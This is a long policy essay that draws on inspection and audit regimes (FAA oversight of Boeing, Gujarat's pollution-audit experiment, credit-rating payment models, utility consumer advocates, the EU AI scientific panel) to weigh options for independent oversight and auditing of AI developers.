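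The law also set up an expert panel to review Boeing. In February 2024 the panel reported that a reorganization had made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who represent the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

A month earlier, a panel had blown off a new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The accident came from a factory mistake, not a design problem, so it doesn't directly test the 2020 certification changes. But federal accident investigators found that weak FAA audits and enforcement had contributed. The FAA responded by limiting production and sending more of its own inspectors into the factories, partly because reviewing Boeing's paperwork had not been enough.

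In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's representatives to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. The representative had already judged that the aircraft failed, so the check worked, but the pressure had continued after the reform. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some aircraft, in alternate weeks. It said this would free its own inspectors to watch the production line.

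### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Sending more inspectors doesn't always help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories exceeded the legal limits. They randomly chose some factories and doubled how often inspectors visited them.

The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and Duflo and colleagues think this is because they went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it concentrated on those it suspected of polluting most. It might inspect one of these ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit. The extra visits went to factories regardless of suspicion, so they found fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator mostly saved its harsh penalties for those.

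Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the regulator picks its targets. They estimated that an inspection the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as a random one. But they found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The threefold estimate depends on the model, because the experiment did not separately test extra inspections at factories the regulator chose.

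The bank studies are compatible with this. Bank supervisors could choose what to look at and press a bank to correct it, and the staff who arrived in Dallas in 1986 followed up by having managers replaced and making more than 500 criminal referrals.

### What carries over to AI companies

Kwon and Casper's comparison with nuclear plants suggests that an inspector placed at an AI company could learn about internal systems that the regulator would not otherwise know to ask about.

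The cost of placing inspectors inside firms depends on which existing program a government copies. Two resident inspectors at each of ten developers would cost about $7 million a year, at IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. Teams as large as the OCC's at the same ten developers would require 360 people and cost about $126 million a year, more than eight times the American testing center's budget for fiscal 2026. Even the smaller program would compete for the few hundred people who test advanced models full-time.

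The law would have to give inspectors access. Even inside OpenAI's offices, METR's researchers couldn't search the company's systems themselves, while a nuclear inspector can go almost anywhere a plant employee can. Equivalent access at an AI company would have to include its internal systems as well as the building.

Rotating inspectors would be harder at AI companies than at banks or nuclear plants. An inspector who has to leave one of 20 large banks has 19 others to go to, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An AI inspector would probably need regular spells at a government institute, where colleagues could question judgments formed inside one company.

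Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can also check firms against detailed requirements, such as how often a plant must test a pump or how much capital a bank must hold. Few such requirements exist for AI models. Without them, an inspector could still report that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run, but would find it harder to say that a completed test was too easy.

Developers already do most of the testing of their own models, so AI oversight starts out closer to the FAA's approach than to the NRC's. But the FAA at least had long-established safety standards and engineers who could challenge Boeing when their managers let them. The 2020 rule against delegating new features too early would also be much harder to apply to AI. Most of an aircraft changes little between versions, but a new AI model may have abilities its developer did not expect, and the regulator would have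 to check the assumptions about nearly all of them.

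## Do auditors report differently when the audited firm no longer picks and pays them?

Gujarat's pollution regulator, which tested the extra government inspections, also relied on private auditors. The state's High Court has required many polluting factories to get a yearly audit since 1996. At first the factories chose and paid their auditors, as AI developers will under the Illinois law. An experiment that changed this arrangement gives the clearest evidence on whether auditors report more honestly when they are independent.

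### The old system

Under the court's scheme, auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported the results to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for false reports.

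But factories could shop around for a cheap and friendly auditor. They paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples they reported. The board, which oversaw about 20,000 factories, considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

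### Four changes at once

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system on 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Each factory in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

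Each visit had a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, so if an auditor falsified the readings from ten visits, the chance that a checker would repeat at least one of them was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the experiment, checkers also visited factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the checkers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the checkers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

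The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but didn't end them. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while checkers reported only 14 percent there.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. When working under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system.

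About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly.

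The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the board's harshest penalties. In more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or had its utilities cut off. Accurate reports reduced pollution because the board already had the authority to punish factories and used it.

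The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine because those factories had a record of violations.

The new fee was about $420 more than factories had been paying. Duflo and colleagues put the total extra cost at around $1,300 per factory, including equipment to reduce pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative because they had to assume how much harm the pollution did.

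Better auditors also couldn't help with the roughly three in ten factories that submitted no report in a given year, a share the new system did not significantly change.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. With a flat fee but no random assignment, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor. Without repeat checks, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the sampling, or take a bribe.

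The experiment provides limited evidence about two of the parts. When the new system began paying auditors for accuracy, the pollution they reported at its factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise in the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a checker had visited one of their factories.

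The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones the factory picks and pays. On this view, the old system was so bad that almost anything would have been better. The result may be unsurprising, but the old system was common. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor, although gulzar05 says that some Indian states randomly assign auditors to small public works such as school buildings.

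### What happened to the scheme afterward

The leaders of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not consent until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed price. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that random assignment was still in use five years later.

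The repeat checks did not continue after the experiment. When Gujarat adopted the reforms, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

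The board was short of staff. According to *Other important issues*, part of a 2022 audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The national auditors also examined 26 factory reports from 2017 to 2019 and found air readings that did not match the board's own inspections or automatic monitors. Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, but prompt repeat checks would have made it easier to tell.

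Other states were slower to act. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, with factories contributing a yearly fee. 3ie reports that by 2019 Odisha had not put this into practice.

National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require auditors to be assigned at random, but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a company assigns itself, so companies may still be able to choose some auditors. Auditors' reports may achieve little if nobody follows them up, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

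### Who pays for credit ratings

The opposite change happened in 1970 at Moody's, an American credit rating agency, which grades how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that made a bond safer or riskier should have affected both ratings.

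S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on the bonds by about 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

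*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the increase differently, arguing that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. After an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with those of an agency that investors paid. Higher ratings also predicted higher profits. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because it had learned more about the companies.

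Both explanations could be partly true. The link to higher fees points to a conflict of interest, but better predictions of default are hard to explain if S&P was only flattering its clients. Evidence from later years also points to a conflict. A study summarized in Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of asset earned them the most money at the time.

Ratings may also be biased when investors pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that agencies may favor ratings that suit their investor clients' positions, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more blame on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays for them. For example, if a good rating on an asset lets a bank hold less capital, the bank also benefits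 from a generous rating. A central pool like Gujarat's avoids both kinds of client, as long as whoever runs it has no stake in the result.

### Inspecting accounting firms

American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors' work. Studies of the PCAOB therefore show what inspecting auditors can achieve when the client still controls the auditor's fee.

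Some governments don't let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries, even if the firms audit companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Audit quality was higher where inspectors had access, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. But countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

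*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent mistakes and fraud in its accounts. The number of faults that inspectors found varied by accounting firm and year, so DeFond and Lennox could compare firms' responses without comparing countries. Firms with more faults went on to give more clients an adverse opinion. The extra adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them, so the firms weren't criticizing everyone to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose.

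Inspection may even improve audits that the PCAOB has no reason to check. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies without a US listing in 55 countries whose accounting firms were registered with the PCAOB. Audits of these companies improved after the firms' first inspections, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone.

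Inspections work less well when auditors can predict them. The checks in Gujarat were unannounced, but *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that audit teams can often guess which audits their own firm will check, and that they concentrate their effort on those. After a good rating, teams go back to working as they did before, but after a bad one they put more effort into later audits of the same client.

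### What AI auditing could copy

A government that wants to reform AI auditing would be safest copying the whole Gujarat package, because the experiment tested its parts only in combination. The separate evidence is strongest for inspecting auditors, although none of it comes from a randomized experiment. The ratings studies suggest that who pays matters, but they differ on how much of the effect is bias. No one has tested random assignment separately, but it plausibly helps, because auditors can't win more clients by being lenient if clients don't choose them.

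The package would be affordable. At IFP's staff costs, an audit like Apollo's pilot with OpenAI would cost about $700,000. Fully repeating one audit in five would add an average of $140,000 per audit.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the study's first year. Only a few organizations can test an advanced model for deception, and a hacking expert may not be able to do that work. The government could choose at random from the auditors qualified for each type of risk, but there might be only two or three for some risks. Auditors would still need a legal right to access, like the one in the Illinois law.

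More fundamentally, repeat checks rely on an established way of measuring. Gujarat's checkers measured a known quantity with a known instrument, so if an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particulates per cubic meter and a checker soon found 400, there was reason to doubt the auditor's report. But two honest testers can reach very different conclusions about an AI model if, for example, they count cheating differently, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Paying AI auditors for matching a second tester's result could therefore reward them for using the same method, even a poor one.

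Some parts of an AI audit can be rechecked, much like a pollution reading. A checker can rerun the same test on the same version of a model, or compare an auditor's scores with the saved transcripts. These checks could catch an auditor who invented or misreported results, but not one who chose a test that was too easy.

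## Does it help to give outsiders and small bodies their own experts?

Even with better audits, the regulator still has to decide what to do about the results. Another approach gives experts to the people affected by the regulator's decisions, or to legislators, and leaves the regulator unchanged. Recent examples include the GovAI Coalition, consultants paid by data center applicants, and EU-funded experts on standards committees. American electricity regulation has used this approach since the 1970s, so the results there are easier to study.

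### Advocates in electricity rate cases

Most American households buy electricity from a utility whose prices need a state commission's approval. A rate case usually begins when the utility's costs have risen and it asks to charge more. The utility files evidence of its costs, and the commission's staff and other parties question that evidence and present their own witnesses at public hearings. The commissioners then vote on which investments customers must pay for, how much profit the utility may earn on those investments, and how to divide the costs among households, shops and factories.

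The approved profit rate, called the allowed return on equity, is the yearly profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money in the business. No law fixes a formula for it, so the utility's economists argue for a high figure and somebody has to argue for a low one. Individual customers couldn't realistically do this, so legislatures created public advocates, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*.

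Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that had set up such an office by law. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. Its lawyers question the utility's witnesses, and its economists or hired experts calculate a different return. The office has a right to everything the utility files in the case, and it can appeal the decision in court. Commissioners can't simply ignore its evidence, because a court could overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

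In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois regulators for a $337 million annual increase, with a return of 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commissioners chose 10.045 percent. The consumer group could claim credit for cutting almost a full percentage point, but the staff's recommendation already accounted for about 85 percent of it.

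### How much advocates lower profits

Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major rate cases for electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Their main estimate compares returns within the same state with and without an advocate, after adjusting for interest rates, fuel prices, politics and other factors. An advocate lowered the allowed return by about 0.45 percentage points. The average utility had $1.75 billion of equity in 2007, so its yearly profit would fall by:

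0.0045 × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million

That was 3.7 percent of the utility's operating income, but only $6.12 a year for each household. Households gained more from the way commissions divided the bill. Where there was an advocate, households paid about $42 a year less and business customers paid more. The $42 estimate is less certain because it depends on only three states that created advocates after 1990.

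The profit that even one average utility loses is several times the cost of an advocate's office. But most of this money moves from shareholders or businesses to households, so it isn't a net gain to society. A return that is too low can also discourage a utility from investing.

It is hard to show that the advocates caused the lower returns, because states didn't create them at random. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that state politics predicted which states would create an advocate better than rising fuel costs did. The same politics could also have produced stricter commissioners. Comparing each state with itself over time removes fixed differences between states, but not the effect of a shift in political mood. Timing is also a problem, because twelve states created their advocates between 1981 and 1984, shortly before allowed returns began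 falling across the country. Adjusting for interest rates, which also fell, should remove much of the timing problem.

Utilities also choose when to file. They were 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case in a given year if the state had an advocate, probably because they expected a worse result. If utilities file only when they expect to do well, decided cases understate the advocate's effect. Correcting for this raised the estimate from 0.33 to 0.45 points.

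To deal with the political problem, Fremeth and colleagues used the fact that some states have an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about state government. States with an ombudsman are more likely to have a utility advocate, but ombudsmen take no part in rate cases. This method gave a larger estimate, 0.83 points. It works only if ombudsmen have no other link to strict commissioners, but consumer-friendly politics could easily lead a state to have both. Advocates probably lower returns, but the true figure could be well above or below 0.45 points.

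### Paying outside groups in California

California also has utilities pay private groups that make a "substantial contribution" to utility cases. The California Legislature left the utility commission to decide which groups qualify. Under the *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, the utility recovers the full amount of the award within a year.

The sums have grown, and groups can wait more than a year for a decision on a claim. The group now called The Utility Reform Network won more than $400,000 in the program's first two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Involvement Pays for Consumer Groups*. By late January 2026, it had been waiting 11 months for a decision on a single claim for $3.1 million, according to *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). An updated CPUC list from April includes a claim for almost $600,000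 that had been pending since December 2024. A group without savings can't hire an economist if it has to wait this long for the money. EDF, an environmental organization, calls the timing of payment a structural barrier.

Companies can also dispute whether a group contributed anything. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, AT&T affiliates asked a court to reverse awards to two groups for work on a merger review. The commission had dismissed the review as moot, and the companies argued that the groups had not helped the commission reach a decision.

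A separate California program for insurance has drawn harsher criticism. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1.43 million in 2025, 97 percent of all the money awarded (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The group's founder wrote the ballot measure behind the program, and the group charges roughly $650 an hour, PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports. An insurers' association calls the program a "cash cow" that rewards delay. Consumer Watchdog told Insurance Journal (2026) that the payments covered work going back to 2021, including 14 cases in which the insurance commissioner had delayed payment. The commissioner has proposed clarifying the test for payment and publishing more about what the groups do and earn.

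Consumer Watchdog (2026) puts the savings from its 2025 cases at $2.35 billion, or $100 for every 6 cents in fees. The total appears to include the whole gap between what insurers asked for and what they got. As in Illinois, the regulator's staff would probably have made much of the cut anyway. But even if the group was responsible for only 1 percent of the savings, that share would be worth 16 times the fees.

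### Advisers for residents near toxic waste

The federal Superfund program cleans up the most contaminated sites in the United States. People who live nearby can read the reports on soil and groundwater, but few can tell whether the conclusions are sound. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore offers community groups grants to hire their own technical adviser, who explains the reports and helps the group comment on cleanup plans. The initial grant can be up to $50,000, according to the EPA. The limit was the same in 1992, and prices have more than doubled since then.

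GAO's *EPA's Superfund TAG Program* (1992) found that technical assistance grants seemed to help residents understand cleanups and take part in them, but that weak publicity and administrative problems might be keeping people from using the program. The EPA's *Technical Assistance Grant Program* (1999) proposed simpler procedures and advances of up to $5,000 to make the grants easier to get, which suggests that paperwork was still a barrier. Groups must also contribute some money or unpaid work of their own, according to eCivis' *Superfund Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program*, and volunteers without an accountant may find that hard to manage.

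GAO's finding concerns understanding and participation. It doesn't show that advisers made cleanups safer or faster, which would be much harder to measure.

Advisers also have limited access. They mostly review the EPA's own documents, and EPA rules allow them to visit the area around the site "if possible." The grant can't pay for new soil or water samples. If a polluter's contractor has drilled its test wells in the wrong places, the adviser can point this out, but someone else has to order new ones.

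### Experts for legislators

Legislators without staff may get their expertise from companies. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with state lawmakers, most of them Republicans, to write model bills. Companies pay $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, while legislators pay $50. ALEC gives legislators finished bills, answers to research questions and expert witnesses for hearings. One Oregon member's staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the legislative session.

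*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) tested whether a lack of time and staff leads lawmakers to rely on model bills. It combined a survey of state legislators with a leaked ALEC list of 231 bills that states had enacted from its models in 1995. The paper's statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy relative to activities such as campaigning, and about two in the state where they spent the most. States that gave legislators more money for staff and research also passed fewer ALEC bills.

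Individual legislators in ten states showed a similar pattern. Those with no committee leadership posts, who had less access to committee staff, took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts. The gap was much larger among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent against 10 percent, and there was no clear gap among the most liberal. Having less access to staff seems to have led lawmakers to copy bills they were already inclined to support.

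These results are correlations from a single year. Junior legislators may copy more bills for other reasons, such as wanting to build a record quickly. Hertel-Fernandez also notes the political scientist Lynda Powell's competing argument that interest groups have more influence in full-time legislatures because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Extra staff could therefore reduce copying without reducing donors' influence.

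Model bills remained common after 1995. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimate in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* that between 1995 and 2013, states enacted 1,573 bills derived from one business group's proposals.

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in the early 1970s. By the mid-1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats chose its studies, and outside experts reviewed them. OTA usually set out the likely effects of several policies without recommending one. Critics complained that a major study could take two years, by which time Congress might already have voted, and some Republicans thought the office was biased.

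The new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995. Congress kept GAO and the Congressional Research Service but no longer had an office devoted to long technical studies. GAO began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and created a larger science team in 2019. The closure's effect on legislation is hard to determine, partly because the House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995.

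### Cost, independence and access

The designs differ most in what the experts can see:

| Who gets the experts | Cost | Who provides the money | What the experts can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility customers | $1 million to $2 million a year per office (2009) | The state budget or a charge on utility bills | Everything the utility files in a rate case |
| Residents near toxic waste | Up to $50,000 for a first grant | The EPA, which also oversees the cleanup | Mainly the EPA's documents |
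| Congress, through OTA | About $22 million a year (mid-1990s) | Congress | What companies volunteered, or what OTA's board subpoenaed |

Utility advocates look the most useful of these for the money, but they aren't fully independent. A governor or attorney general usually appoints the head of the office and could choose someone timid. Some advocates depend on the state budget and others on a charge on utility bills, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy. California's outside groups don't need a governor's approval, but the commission they criticize must approve their fees.

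Advocates' workload is also growing. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that advocates now have to attend working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as rate cases. An office of a dozen people can't attend all of these and still check a utility's accounts closely. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates had more effect on utilities with a larger share of their state's market, which suggests that advocates concentrate on the cases that matter to most customers.

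An AI advocate would not have the advantage of a rate case. A utility needs the commission's approval to raise its prices, so it has to hand over evidence and defend it. Developers can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so there would be no hearing for an advocate to take part in. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, an office of 12 would cost about $4.2 million a year. But in California its staff would have no right to read the confidential risk summaries that developers send the state under SB 53. Giving the office that right would cost very little and would probably do more good than doubling its staff.

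An AI advocate would also need a clearly defined client. Utility advocates formally represent all customers but seem to favor households over businesses. People affected by AI have less in common than utility customers do. An artist worried about copyright and a hospital that wants better software might disagree about what their advocate should ask for.

Utility advocates can already help with one AI issue, because state commissions decide how much other customers must pay for data centers' new power lines.

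### The EU's panel of AI experts

The EU has applied part of this approach to AI through its scientific panel. The panel's 60 members began renewable two-year terms on June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They first met in person on November 23, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, so it helps small regulators more than it helps outsiders.

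The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides pay for members of the scientific panel only for tasks that the AI Office requests, not for membership itself. Each task can have a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) gave no daily rate. Members can also start work on their own initiative, for instance on a warning about a dangerous model, but the rules provide only for their expenses. The arrangement is cheap, but it encourages members to work on the AI Office's questions before their own.

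Panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. But the rule doesn't apply to their employers. The Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, the founder of AVERI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models in partnership with OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the most experienced testers. The panel's secretariat has to keep members away from tasks where they have a conflict of interest.

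The panel has no direct access to developers' information. If a rapporteur needs a company's documents, at least a third of the members, or 20 people, must support the request. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to approve or refuse the request. If it approves and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them.

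A formal warning needs a majority of the panel. It can lead the Commission to investigate the model or put its developer under the stricter rules for systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office can also close the warning without acting. A utility advocate can appeal to a court if the utility commission rejects its evidence, but the regulation gives the panel no similar right.

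National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, which could matter a great deal to member states with almost no AI staff. The AI Office must consider how much time the experts have and whether every country is getting a fair share of their help. If each of the 27 member states made one successful request a year, the panel's 60 members would have to fill 81 places on those tasks.
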